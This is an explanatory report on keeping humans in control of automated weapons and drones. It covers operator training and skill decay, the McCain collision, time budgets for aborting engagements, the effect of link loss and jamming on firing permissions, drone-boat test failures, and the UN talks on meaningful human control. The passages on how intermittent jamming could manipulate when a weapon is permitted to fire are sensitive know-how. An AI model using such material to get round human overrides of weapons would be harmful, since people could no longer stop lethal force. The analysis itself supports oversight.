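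If a crew has ten seconds to decide, a delay of a few seconds could determine the outcome. An operator who had refresher training last month may still not know what has been happening in the sky for the past hour. Cowen and Williams therefore prefer semi-automatic operation where time allows, because an operator who must approve each action has to stay involved. They also recommend giving operators tasks and simulated events to keep them alert. A unit that used simulated events during a live watch would have to make sure nobody fired at a simulated aircraft or dismissed a real one as part of the exercise.

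Hawley and colleagues warn that automation gives crew members fewer reasons to talk to one another, so they may be out of practice at coordinating when they suddenly need to.

### USS John S. McCain

In 2017 the crew of the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain lost control of the ship even though it was working properly. The ship's computerized steering and speed controls were automated, but they were not an autonomous weapon. Still, like a weapon crew in an emergency, the sailors had to work out what state the machine was in and regain control of it.

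Before dawn on August 21, the ship was entering the crowded Singapore Strait. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* describes what happened over the next five minutes:

1. The captain saw that the helmsman was having trouble steering and adjusting the speed at the same time. He ordered a sailor at the neighboring station, the lee helm, to take over the throttles.
2. During the change, someone accidentally transferred the steering to the lee helm too. This moved the rudder to the center. The ship had needed a little right rudder to stay on course, so it began to turn left.
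3. The helmsman's controls no longer worked, and he reported a loss of steering.
4. The captain ordered the ship to slow down. Nobody had linked the two throttles, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. The right one kept its speed for another 68 seconds, which turned the ship further left.
5. Sailors at a backup station in the stern took control of the steering about three minutes after the helmsman's report. They did not check the rudder setting first and briefly steered left.

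The ship crossed in front of the tanker Alnic MC, which struck its side. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

The McCain's crew believed that the steering had failed, but the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that it had worked throughout. According to the board's findings, reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, the console shared by the helm and lee helm had an emergency button that would have returned steering to manual control there. If the crew had pressed it when they thought they had lost steering, they would probably have avoided the collision.

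The button would have worked even though the crew had misunderstood the problem. An override like this puts the machine into a known state whatever has gone wrong, so operators can use it without diagnosing the fault. People also tend to remember simple physical actions such as pressing a button, but operators still have to learn when to press it.

More manual control was not necessarily safer. The ship was running in "backup manual" mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of steering, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*. Soule, a commentator who summarized the board's report, writes that the ship typically used this mode. He adds that it is still unclear who transferred the steering, since both sailors involved said they were transferring only the throttles.

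The main problem here was that sailors had never learned a skill. Several people on the bridge lacked basic knowledge of the steering system, especially of how to transfer control between stations. The Navy found that their trainers did not know enough either, and that the senior officer responsible for training standards lacked a general understanding of the procedure. Soule notes that sailors could qualify without demonstrating a transfer. The ship's written instructions did not explain how to do one.

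Several of the sailors on watch were temporarily assigned from USS Antietam, a cruiser with very different steering controls, and may have been competent on their own ship. Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* reports that Singapore's investigators also thought inadequate training and familiarization might have contributed to the collision.

The NTSB found that the sailors on the bridge, particularly the lee helmsman, were acutely tired, which worsened their awareness and response. Better training would not have fixed their fatigue. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* names the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause of the collision, because it had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures.

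### Why the Navy brought back physical throttles

The Navy surveyed its crews after the accident. Their most common request was for throttles they could physically move, said Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's ship programs (USNI News, *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*, 2019). He called the touchscreen system "overly complex". The Navy planned to install physical throttles on every destroyer of this class that had the touchscreens, starting in the summer of 2020.

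Physical throttles make it easier for a sailor to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed, according to the NTSB report quoted by Task & Purpose. This directly addresses the mismatch that sharpened the McCain's turn, but does less about the accidental transfer of steering that came first. A survey of sailors' preferences is weaker evidence than a comparison of their errors, though here the sailors and the investigators agreed.

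The Navy also wanted ships of the same class to show information in the same place on every screen. Sailors who move between these ships would then have less to relearn. Cowen and Williams write that "no amount of training can compensate" for displays that hide what the automation is doing.

### How to maintain skills, and what it costs

Airlines allow pilots to turn off the autopilot for practice, but Casner and colleagues think that flying by hand while following the flight director's instructions is probably not enough. The pilot moves the controls, but the computer still calculates how to steer. A Patriot crew that pressed the buttons for an engagement the computer had chosen would have the same problem. To practice judgment, the crew could classify ordinary air traffic before the computer's labels appeared, then compare their answers with the labels. This would require a change to the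 display but little extra time away from the job.

Requalification rules can set different intervals for different skills. Under the American rules, as Casner and colleagues describe them, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in conditions clear enough to navigate by sight. The limit is six months for flying on instruments, which is more demanding. An armed force could similarly test crews often on judgment and less often on button sequences. An annual test looks too infrequent for either, because people quickly lose accuracy even on physical tasks.

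Examiners should record a crew's first attempt, because in combat the crew would have only one. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. A crew that fails twice in the morning and passes in the afternoon may have relearned the task that day.

The main drawback of more frequent practice is the time it takes. Suppose a battalion has 12 crews and each session takes a day. Two sessions a year would take 24 crew-days, and monthly sessions would take 144, plus the time of instructors and scenario writers. Crews on deployment may have nobody to replace them at the console. But accidents can also be expensive. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* estimates the damage from that accident at more than $223 million, and the ship did not return to operations for almost three years. A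 commander cannot calculate whether extra practice would be worth the time without knowing how many accidents it would prevent.

Simulators make practice cheaper and safer. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can help maintain reasoning skills, so crews may not need a full replica of the console to practice the skills they are most likely to lose. But Hawley and colleagues point out that a simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody knows about.

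A few anecdotes suggest that drills in degraded modes, in which a crew works without some of its equipment, are useful. Two months before the McCain accident, another collision left the destroyer USS Fitzgerald unable to steer from its usual station. The crew steered it home from the stern, which the Navy says crews seldom do but frequently practice. One McCain sailor who swam out of a flooding compartment said his blindfolded escape training had been essential.

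Such drills can also lead to mistaken overrides. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, which urges bridge teams to rehearse steering failures often, describes a civilian mariner who mistook his ringing phone for the alarm. He took control of the steering from the stern without permission while another ship was alongside. Crews therefore need to practice confirming an emergency as well as responding to one, and some drills should include false alarms.

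### Skills that are no longer worth keeping

Some manual skills are not worth practicing. Anti-aircraft gunners once found their targets by sight and sound, but no one could intercept a ballistic missile that way. Even Hawley and colleagues, who document the dangers of automation at length, conclude that modern air defense is too complex to run without it. Crews could never calculate an intercept by hand in time, and practicing it would take hours away from other training.

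The crew would still need to decide when to use automatic mode, know which mode each battery is in, judge whether a track is real, and hold fire or abort. In the F-18 shootdown of 2003, the crew needed to doubt a false track, not guide an interceptor by hand. Crews also have to keep working with damaged equipment. After the McCain's collision, warnings covered its navigation displays, and the crew had to rely partly on what sailors call "seaman's eye" to reach port.

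Most of the skills operators still need after the interception is automated involve reasoning, which Casner's pilots had kept less well than their hand skills. Automation therefore reduces training less than it might seem to, because it removes physical tasks that people remember fairly well and leaves judgments that need frequent practice.

Some manual practice is also useful even if a crew would never do the task by hand in combat. An operator might need two minutes to classify a track unaided, which is far too slow against a missile, but hundreds of repetitions in a simulator can build the quick pattern recognition that experts rely on. Before cutting a manual drill, a commander should find out whether it only prepares crews to replace the computer or also teaches them to judge the computer's output.

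## Can an operator stop the system in time?

A crew may notice a mistake and know how to correct it but still act too late. Every weapon action becomes irreversible at some point, and an override works only if it takes effect before then. Crews often have time to check a doubtful track if the object is slow. If it is fast, or if the radio link has failed, the result depends mostly on settings chosen beforehand.

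### Ways to stop an engagement

Public documents describe several ways to stop an air-defense weapon or an armed drone, and each has a point after which it no longer helps.

| Override | Who can order it | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding approval | The crew member who decides whether to fire | A shot already approved |
| "Cease fire" | The air-defense commander, or a lower level with delegated authority | The flight of missiles already launched |
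| "Hold fire" | The same people | A hit that happens before crews can stop the missile |
| Switching from automatic to semi-automatic mode | The crew, under its commander's orders | A launch that has already happened |
| Taking launchers off ready status | A commander or the crew | The computer's choice of target, which may still stand when the launchers return to ready |
| Aborting a missile in flight | The crew | A hit |
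| Recalling a drone | Its operator, while the link works | A final dive too steep or too close to break off |
| Preset behavior when the link fails | Whoever plans the mission | Anything the planner did not foresee |

Withholding approval is the easiest of these. Most of the others need an order to pass through several people or machines first.

According to US Air Force doctrine, the area air defense commander sets a "weapons control status", a standing rule on when units may fire, and issues fire control orders. The commander may delegate both to the tactical level. Under "weapons free", units may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defense or on a direct order. Even "weapons hold" leaves room for a mistake like the Tornado shootdown of 2003, in which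 the crew that fired was acting under a self-defense rule.

A fire control order applies to a particular engagement. In long-standing American usage, "cease fire" means that an air-defense unit must stop firing at an aircraft but keep tracking it, while missiles already in flight continue toward the target. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, which also requires crews to stop missiles in flight if the equipment allows it. An officer who sees a missile chasing a friendly jet and calls "cease fire" has given the wrong order. "Hold fire" also sounds like "weapons hold". Crews need to practice these phrases because an order can have effects the speaker didn't intend, which is what made the order to bring Patriot's launchers to ready so dangerous in 2003.

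Somebody also has to give the order, and the staff above USS Gettysburg let almost five minutes pass without doing so.

### The time budget

The time an operator has to spare is a subtraction:

*time to spare* = *time until the act is irreversible* − (*time to notice* + *time to diagnose* + *time to decide* + *time to transmit*)

If the result is negative, the override arrives too late, however good the operator's judgment was.

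Suppose a battery first detects an object 25 kilometers away, flying straight toward it. The object would arrive in about 83 seconds at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, or in about 29 seconds at 850 meters per second. Suppose also that the crew needs 22 seconds to override the system: 5 to notice something odd, 10 to diagnose it by checking IFF and asking another unit, 5 to decide and 2 to send the command.

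Compared with the time to impact, the crew seems to have 61 seconds to spare in the first case and 7 in the second. But if the object is a friendly aircraft, the danger is the battery's own missile, and the crew must act before it hits the aircraft. Some close-range weapons in Bode and Watts's catalogue take about six seconds from detection to engagement. If this battery is in automatic mode and fires just as quickly, with an interceptor that averages 1,000 meters per second, the interceptor and the aircraft fly toward each other and meet much sooner.

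If the battery has to destroy a real attacker at least five kilometers away, it could also wait to fire until the last moment that still allows this. The table compares the two settings, assuming the crew can abort the interceptor until it hits.

| | Object at 300 m/s | Object at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Object would reach the battery after | 83 seconds | 29 seconds |
| **Battery fires after 6 seconds:** interceptor hits after | 24 seconds | 17 seconds |
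| Crew's time to spare | 2 seconds | 5 seconds too late |
| **Battery waits for its last useful shot:** interceptor hits after | 67 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Crew's time to spare | 45 seconds | 2 seconds |

For the slower object, waiting raises the margin from 2 seconds to 45, far more than training could add. But waiting also leaves the battery time for only one shot, so it cannot fire again if the object is a real missile and the interceptor misses.

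Crews' times also vary between attempts, so an average margin of two seconds may not be enough. If about two-thirds of attempts took between 16 and 28 seconds, a crew with that margin would succeed only about six times in ten.

Training can shorten the first three human delays. A crew that already knows which friendly flights are due might diagnose the problem in 3 seconds instead of 10. In the hardest case in the table, where the battery fires early at a fast object, the override would then come two seconds early instead of five seconds late.

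Many weapons fire rounds that cannot be aborted after launch, such as shells, so the crew must stop the system before it fires. A crew that needs 22 seconds cannot stop a weapon that fires after 6. If the weapon waits for its last useful shot, it launches after about 62 seconds at the slower object and 19 seconds at the faster one. The crew would then have about 40 seconds to spare with the slower object but would be about 3 seconds late with the faster one.

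In semi-automatic mode, the crew also has a deadline for deciding whether to fire. If it is still checking the fast object after 19 seconds, it has in effect decided to let the object through.

### Slow and broken links

A remote operator also loses time to the radio link. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target or receives one, then dives and explodes. Suppose it starts its dive two kilometers from the target at 50 meters per second. It will hit in 40 seconds, and it needs the last two seconds to turn away. Its video takes three seconds to reach the operator, and a command takes three seconds to travel back, so the operator has 32 seconds to notice a mistake, diagnose it and decide.

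That may be enough if the target was wrong from the start. But if a bus drives into the area ten seconds before impact, the operator has only two seconds to see it, recognize it and act. The munition is also 150 meters closer than the video shows.

If the link fails completely, the operator can do nothing, and the munition follows whatever behavior its planners preset. It might circle, fly home, crash in an empty place or continue its attack. Under the 2012 DoD directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost communications was not allowed to select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. It could still attack a target selected earlier, even if the operator had since learned that the target was wrong.

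The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, which replaced an earlier one, requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Without a link to the operator, the weapon can only end the engagement.

An intermittent link is harder to plan for than one that fails permanently. In a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli considers a loitering munition that loses its link and its satellite navigation while decoys confuse its sensors. The munition correctly holds off attacking, but then the link briefly returns, or a target track looks stable for a few seconds. If the software restores full permission as soon as one reading improves, an enemy could use short bursts of jamming to influence when the weapon is allowed to fire.

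Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The weapon should lose a permission the moment the evidence for it fails. To regain it, the weapon should need sustained good readings, confirmation from an independent source, a new instruction from the operator, or some combination of these. One clean image after 30 seconds of corrupted ones should not be enough. To check this, testers would jam a weapon on and off and plot which actions it was permitted to take at each moment.

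An enemy who knew about such a rule could jam constantly and create a safe zone. Oktenli answers that the weapon should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed, so it could still navigate, keep watching a track or return to a set area. This is reasonable for a munition that can wait, but the target under the jamming still survives. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defense facing a mass attack would need a different rule. The essay is a proposal and includes no test results.

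### The Oerlikon accident of 2007

Some machines fail too quickly for anyone to intervene. On October 12, 2007, a twin-barreled 35-millimeter Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 at the army's training center in Lohatla. All nine belonged to the same air-defense regiment, according to the South African Department of Defence's *Defence on accident during operation Seboka* (2007).

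The popular account of a robot gone rogue began with the first news reports. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, described a "wildly swinging computerised" gun that sprayed shells until it had emptied two 250-round magazines, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) repeated the officer's story and reported theories about a software glitch.

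The official account describes a much shorter event, with a fatal burst lasting one-eighth of a second. Four days after the accident, Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota told parliament that technicians had just finished repairing the gun, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). The gun was one of eight standing 20 meters apart in a line facing north, and it was the soldiers' first day using live ammunition in the exercise. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the mount swung 90 degrees to the left and fired eight shells in two seconds. That swing would have pointed the barrels along the line, at the neighboring crews.

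The two durations conflict, unless the longer one includes the time the gun spent swinging. Even then, eight shells is far fewer than hundreds, and nobody could have fought to control the gun during a burst that short. If the officer did try to stop it, she probably had no chance.

*Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that a board of inquiry found a mechanical cause, a broken connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. Inspectors found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board and the police both ruled out negligence and a software fault.

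Richard Young, who ran a defense technology company, disagreed about the negligence. He told Engelbrecht that the available information suggested the gun's end-stops were missing. End-stops keep a gun from turning outside a set arc, and Young said they would also have cut off the mount's electrical and hydraulic systems. If he was right, the broken part made the gun turn, but the missing stops let it turn far enough to kill people. Young was an outside expert working from incomplete information, and the inquiry's reported findings don't show whether he was right.

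The established facts are a mechanical failure and a very short burst of fire. None of the findings involves a computer choosing the soldiers as targets. The accident is still relevant to automated weapons because better-trained operators could not have prevented the deaths once the gun began to turn. The soldiers could only have been protected by inspecting the pins, fitting physical stops or keeping people away from anywhere the gun could point.

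The army stopped firing all its 35-millimeter anti-aircraft guns while it looked for the cause, according to a reply in parliament published by the People's Assembly. The board recommended inspecting and maintaining the guns before using them again, training without live ammunition, redesigning the guns for safer handling, and retesting them before the army accepted them back.

### The Navy's drone-boat tests in 2025

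Drone boats move slowly enough to give operators more time, but in a series of US Navy tests, operators often had no good way to use it.

| 2025 | What went wrong | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Boats rejected commands and idled during an attempt to launch 30 | Towed them to shore overnight |
| June | A boat under tow started its engine and capsized the boat towing it | Rescued the captain |
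| July | A boat stalled, and another ran into it | Were still diagnosing the stalled boat |
| August | A satellite outage cut off about two dozen boats | Halted operations for almost an hour |

The Wall Street Journal reported the May failure that November, in a story excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The boats used Lattice, software from the defense company Anduril. Idling is a natural safe state for a boat that receives commands it cannot accept. But the idle boats became a potential hazard to the other vessels in the exercise, and crews were still towing them in at nine the next morning.

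The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. Anduril has told Reuters that the failures Reuters documented in the company's drones were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests.

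DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the brief official account of the June accident. The Naval Information Warfare Systems Command said that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine of a boat under tow, but did not say whether a person or a malfunction had sent it. The boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Training might prevent an operator from sending a wrong command, but it would not prevent a software fault. Disconnecting the engine before towing would protect the captain in both cases.

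In July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix its software, a second drone boat hit its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone-on-drone boat collision off California* (2025) adds that the second boat hit a wave just before the collision and appeared to continue on its course afterward. If it did continue, neither its software nor an operator stopped it immediately after the impact.

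A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both came from a mix of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external software controlling them. The Navy and the two boat makers, BlackSea and Saronic, declined to comment.

The August failure had a simpler cause. Starlink, the SpaceX satellite internet service the boats depended on, went down worldwide. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the outage left the boats bobbing off the California coast. The Navy had been warned in April 2025, when a safety report on tests with several boats and flying drones found that Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The report also blamed problems with two other suppliers' radio and network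 equipment. Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, thinks the benefits of such a cheap and widely available service outweigh the risk of an outage. That risk is harder to accept for an armed boat that keeps going when it loses its connection than for a patrol boat that stops.

The Navy and the Pentagon made some changes after these failures. In June, the Navy paused the activity for a safety review and said it was adding safety procedures, which it did not describe. After the July collision, Reuters found, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies providing control software. The Navy office that buys drone boats also came under review. These are mostly changes to suppliers and management, and the public accounts don't mention new operator training or a new way to stop a boat. Directive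 3000.09, which requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, does not apply to unarmed boats.

### Drone boats in 2026

The Navy nevertheless moved on to larger exercises and real operations. By late March 2026, its GARC, a five-meter speedboat made by BlackSea, had patrolled for more than 450 hours and covered over 2,200 nautical miles in the war with Iran. *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026) also reports that another failed test in the Middle East had recently left one of the boats inoperable, according to a source briefed on it. A Pentagon spokesman called the GARC "an emerging capability" and declined to discuss the setbacks.

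Those patrols averaged about five knots, whereas BlackSea advertises a range of 700 nautical miles at 22 knots. The figures are good evidence that the boats can stay at sea, but weaker evidence that operators can stop one quickly.

In June, the same type of boat took part in BALTOPS, a major NATO naval exercise. Its first live-fire exercise was the sinking of the retired warship USS Peleliu off Hawaii on July 17, part of the large multinational exercise RIMPAC, according to Defense News' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). That month, American forces used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike a naval base in Iran, their first use of sea drones in combat. Sarah Weinstein, who commands the division that ran the live-fire exercise, had said in June that the work was at an early stage and its direction was still open.

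The reports of these events describe what the boats hit or where they patrolled. They omit how often operators had to intervene, how long it took and whether the exercises included planned failures, none of which can be inferred from a successful strike on an old hull.

### One person supervising many vehicles

Operators can control GARCs one at a time or as a swarm. As the number of vehicles grows, each one gets less of the operator's attention, and a vehicle in trouble may have to wait its turn.

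Suppose that problems arise at random across a fleet and that each takes an operator two minutes to resolve. If *b* is the share of time the operator is busy and *s* is the time each problem takes, queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator gets to a new problem:

*average wait* = *s* × *b* ÷ (2 × (1 − *b*))

| Problems per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Distance a boat travels at 22 knots while waiting |
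|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 15 seconds | 170 meters |
| 12 | 40% | 40 seconds | 450 meters |
| 24 | 80% | 4 minutes | 2.7 kilometers |

When problems double from 12 to 24 an hour, the wait becomes six times as long. At 24, the operator still has 12 free minutes an hour, so a commander looking only at the total workload might think the operator could handle more boats. The July collision happened in a similar way, with people busy on one boat while another was heading toward it.

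Real problems also tend to occur at the same time. If an outage stopped 24 boats and each needed two minutes of attention afterward, the last boat would wait 46 minutes. A single command to the whole swarm would be far quicker, but a mistaken one would also reach every boat, and stopping them all could leave them drifting in a shipping lane.

This calculation also assumes that the operator notices each problem as soon as it arises. The complacency experiment by Parasuraman and his colleagues suggests otherwise, since volunteers who were busy with other tasks overlooked most of the faults that consistently reliable automation missed. Each volunteer supervised only one automated system, so the result doesn't show how many boats a navy should give one person. But it is a strong reason to use alarms that don't depend on the operator looking at the right boat.

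Too many alarms would recreate the problem. The Cipher Brief recommends ranking alerts, removing duplicates, and limiting how many priority alerts one person can receive in a given time. The system would then be designed around a fixed limit on human attention. This seems right, provided that someone checks what the filter leaves out, since there may be more emergencies than the limit allows.

### How interfaces help and hinder

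A good interface can save an operator several seconds at each step. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) based on a research review and expert interviews, says operators must be able to observe a system's status, predict its behavior and direct what it does. These abilities correspond closely to noticing a problem, diagnosing it and making an override take effect. If a display only shows the system's status, the operator can see an accident happening but cannot prevent it.

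Puscas cites suggestions that the interface should show the system's mode and how close the system is to its limits, and should support the change to manual control. According to research on cars, this change matters because drivers are especially likely to crash when a car is somewhere between partly and highly automated, and they believe the car is doing more than it is. An officer who takes over a drone swarm mid-maneuver could make the same mistake.

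Designers can also save time by letting operators directly control the result they care about. Puscas reports that operators of reconnaissance drones wanted to "fly the camera" and had little interest in steering the aircraft. Designers therefore looked for interfaces that removed direct control of roll, pitch and yaw. The equivalent override would be a button that sends a boat to a safe area without anyone having to steer it.

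But a simple screen can make a system harder to supervise. Many specialists have told Puscas or written that a tidy display hides complexity without removing it. An operator might see one green "ready" light and not know that the software has switched to a backup sensor. The display should leave out details that don't affect the mission, but it should show a degraded sensor because that does affect it.

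Explanations can also come too late. Puscas distinguishes "explainable AI", which gives reasons after the system has acted, from a transparent display, which shows what the system is doing now. Explainable AI can help a crew learn from an exercise, when there is an afternoon to discuss one decision, but a crew with ten seconds to veto a shot needs a transparent display.

The USS Vincennes case shows how hard it is to divide blame between a display and its users. Puscas writes that a poorly designed interface led to the airliner being identified as a fighter, and that overconfidence in Aegis kept the crew from challenging the identification. The ship's data tapes fit the first claim better than the second, because the "F-14" label that nobody successfully challenged came from a sailor, not Aegis.

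Interfaces can also help keep operators alert. Puscas mentions designs that have operators search for particular objects or investigate anomalies, and messages that prompt them to check the system's status. One expert she interviewed was still pessimistic about command centers where something suddenly happens after a long quiet period. The expert said it is difficult to make sense of the situation then, "no matter how good the interface is".

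Some designers would have the system signal when it needs input or cannot determine what to do. It might also stop altogether if it detected that someone else had suddenly replaced the operator. The signal fits the time budget well because it alerts the operator before the system acts. Automatic stopping needs more care, because it could cause an accident if a missile battery stopped during a hurried change of shift or a boat stopped in front of a tanker.

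Engineers have begun to write such needs down as testable requirements. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 of them from standards and research on people working with robots, and sorts them into six groups. One group covers the basic limits of the system and a person's power to override it. Another covers control during operation, including who authorizes a restart after a failure. Such a requirement might have helped in the June towing accident if it had required a person to confirm the stray command before the engine could start. The taxonomy shows designers what to specify, but it does not measure how much faster or more reliable any of these features would make an override.

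## What this means for human control over weapons

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons. Most of the standards they have considered rely partly on the operator, but none states how many errors an operator must catch or how quickly.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The British advocacy group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a critique of the UK government's policy on autonomous weapons. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea in 2016, starting from two situations that hardly anyone defends. In one, a machine uses force without any human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding what is happening. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out both situations.

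Several writers have since spelled out the phrase, and their versions ask different things of the operator:

- Roff and Moyes want predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, the possibility of timely intervention, and someone who answers for the result.
- Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre asked in 2015 for informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with properly trained operators. Their list does not include stopping the weapon after launch, which nobody can do with a bullet or a shell.
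- The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people behind it. At least one person involved in its design or use must also understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it. That person could be an engineer or a commander.

A ship's gun that fires six seconds after it detects a missile probably fails Roff and Moyes's standard in automatic mode, because six seconds is too short for a timely intervention. It could meet Horowitz and Scharre's standard if the captain switched it on knowing what it would fire at and had a trained crew. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also ask whether the gun holds fire when the captain would want it to, such as when an airliner passes.

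The US government uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of referring to human control. It defended this choice in its 2018 paper for the UN talks, arguing that an operator who reflexively approves every strike a computer recommends may have full control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. Conversely, a captain who carefully writes a narrow firing rule has used judgment, even if nobody can stop the gun once it starts firing.

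The other difference is that supporters of meaningful human control want a minimum level of control that every weapon must meet, while what counts as "appropriate" can vary from weapon to weapon. This difference is smaller in practice, because until someone specifies how to measure "meaningful" control, a government can interpret the word about as loosely as "appropriate".

### What the UN expert group has written

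The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems has been drafting "elements of an instrument" since 2024, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group had already called for adequate operator training and limits on targets, duration and scope in its 2023 report, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

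The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated December 18, covers the operator in more detail:

| Subject | What states should do | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Give operators and commanders appropriate training, so that they understand the system's capabilities and limitations | How well they must perform |
| Automation bias | Prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible" | Which measures work, and how much bias is too much |
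| Intervention | Keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and stop the system from significantly changing its own mission without a person | When a person must be able to step in |
| Deactivation | Make sure people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, "and/or" build in self-destruction or something similar | How many seconds count as timely |

The phrase "human judgement and control" combines the American term with the one its critics use, so each side can interpret it as supporting its own standard. The "and/or" in the last row matters more to an operator, because a loitering munition that destroys itself after an hour appears to satisfy the clause even if nobody can call it off during that hour.

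These are recommendations, introduced by "should". In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the opening of the part on testing, training and automation bias. The coalition explained in its statement to the session, *Box IV* (2026), that it wanted the text to become legally binding. But the women's peace organization WILPF reported that some delegations still opposed concepts related to human control.

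By July 2026 the group had a draft report that went further in some respects. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) listed the provisions it considered essential, including testing in realistic and variable conditions and target identification that is "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC said these provisions are what make human control meaningful.

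The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, after late changes. The United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that the two countries had the group cut requirements for predictable and reliable operation and for considering ethics. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. Neither account mentions the clauses on training and automation bias.

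Dropping the word "predictable" would still weaken any training clause. Crews learn when to doubt a system by learning the conditions in which it goes wrong. If its errors follow no teachable pattern, instructors can only tell crews to be careful, and that warning did little good in the spacecraft experiment.

The report also settled on a working description of an autonomous weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, explains that the description covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention. The group's chair told delegates that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Patriot therefore seems to qualify even when its crew approves every shot, whereas under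 the American directive its category depends on its operating mode.

Sari points out that in a network of sensors and launchers, the parts that work together may change from one attack to the next, so people may not be able to say in advance what "the weapon" consists of. This would make it hard to decide who needs training, because an analyst monitoring a distant radar might become part of an autonomous weapon's crew for a few minutes without knowing it.

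Turkey stated for the record that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and judgment set no new legal standard. It added that the references should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control.

### What the November 2026 conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on November 21 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so any of the 128 member states could block a stronger result.

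*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last hours of the talks from a treaty supporter's point of view. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three they were gone.

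The positions behind this outcome have changed little. The United States favors voluntary norms, and Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that both have opposed new binding rules as unnecessary. They are partly right, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. But that general rule gives an army no way to find out whether a crew can recognize an unlawful target.

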